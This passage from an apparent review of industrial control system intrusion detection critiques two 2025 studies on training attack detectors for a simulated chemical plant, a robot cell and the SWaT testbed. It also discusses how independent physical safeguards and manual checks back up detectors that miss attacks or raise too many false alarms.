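Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, used a search program to generate attacks for training detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and a robot cell that stacks plastic blocks. The program looked for manipulations that differed from earlier ones and pushed the process away from normal operation. Whenever the detector missed an attack or raised a false alarm, the researchers added the misjudged data to its training set. They also included harmless sensor drift so that the detector would learn to tolerate it.

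They then tested the detector on newly generated attacks and compared it with three neural forecasting models.

| Detector | Chemical plant: attacks found | Chemical plant: false alarms | Robot cell: attacks found | Robot cell: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on generated attacks | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Convolutional network | 103 of 103 | 38 of 103 | 8 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
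| GRU network | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 | 5 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| LSTM network | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 | 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

In the chemical plant, the new detector missed 14 attacks that the others found, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Hu and colleagues attribute the forecasting models' false alarms to sensor drift, which was present in their own detector's training data. In the robot cell, most variables are either on or off, and an attack may show in only a few of them, so the forecasting models' total error often stayed low.

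The same search program produced the training and test attacks, and the chemical-plant attacks mostly pushed the same four sensors past their limits. The test therefore shows that the detector recognises new examples of familiar attacks. As the gas-pipeline experiments showed, this does not mean it would recognise a different kind of attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to some previously unknown attacks.

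Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, generated adversarial examples without a simulator. They altered rows from SWaT's attack recording until a neural network misclassified them, which does not ensure that the altered rows are physically possible. They trained three classifiers on 112,480 such rows combined with normal data, then tested the classifiers on the same attack recording.

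They report 95% accuracy, but the counts are much less encouraging:

- The best classifier flagged 34,060 of 53,900 attack samples, or 63%, with no false positives.
- A single decision tree flagged 59% in its best run but only 46 samples in a typical one.
- A random forest flagged none and still had an accuracy of 88%.

SWaT's longest attack lasts 35,880 seconds, so the best classifier could have reached its total by finding only that attack. Even the 63% is weak evidence about unseen attacks, because each generated row was an altered copy of a test row.

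### What protects the plant when the detector fails?

Plants have other safeguards, which Hu and colleagues measured in a rare set of experiments. The simulated chemical plant shuts down automatically when a critical reading passes a safety limit, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kilopascals. Of 336 attacks, 308 ended in such a shutdown. Hu and colleagues count these as successful attacks because production stopped, although a shutdown is much less dangerous than a burst reactor.

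The robot cell has built-in alarms, such as one for an open safety door. Of 300 attacks, 54 had no effect, 104 set off an alarm and stopped the robot at once, and 142 disrupted the work without setting off an alarm. The alarms caught 42% of the attacks that had an effect. An attacker can also exploit the alarms, because a false door signal stops the machine just as an open door would.

Such safeguards add most when they do not share equipment with the detector. Suppose a detector misses 40% of attacks that would overfill a tank, and a float switch that closes the inlet fails once in 100 times. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in

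$$0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.4\%$$

of the attacks. That calculation no longer holds if the switch sends its signal through a PLC that the intruder controls. In the intrusions that the FBI described in 2026, altered control programs had disabled automatic shutdowns along with the alarms. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve would still work, because it does not depend on the PLC or on the reported level.

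Adding a meter on WADI's unmetered demand would make a tank equation possible, and adding a second level sensor with its own data path would expose a false reading from the first. Both sensors need maintenance, and a worn sensor that disagrees with a good one causes false alarms.

People can check the plant without trusting its network, for example by reading a gauge on a tank. As with the imaginary tank, this helps only if the detector keeps hidden errors too small to cause harm before the next check.

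False alarms use up the time needed for these checks. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* (2026) reports that buyers cannot tell which metric a vendor optimised for, although that choice affects how many false alerts reach the control room. It also describes a test in which a detector based on a large language model was applied to individual parts of SWaT. The detector produced almost constant alerts in all but one part, which would leave an operator no practical way to pick out a real attack.
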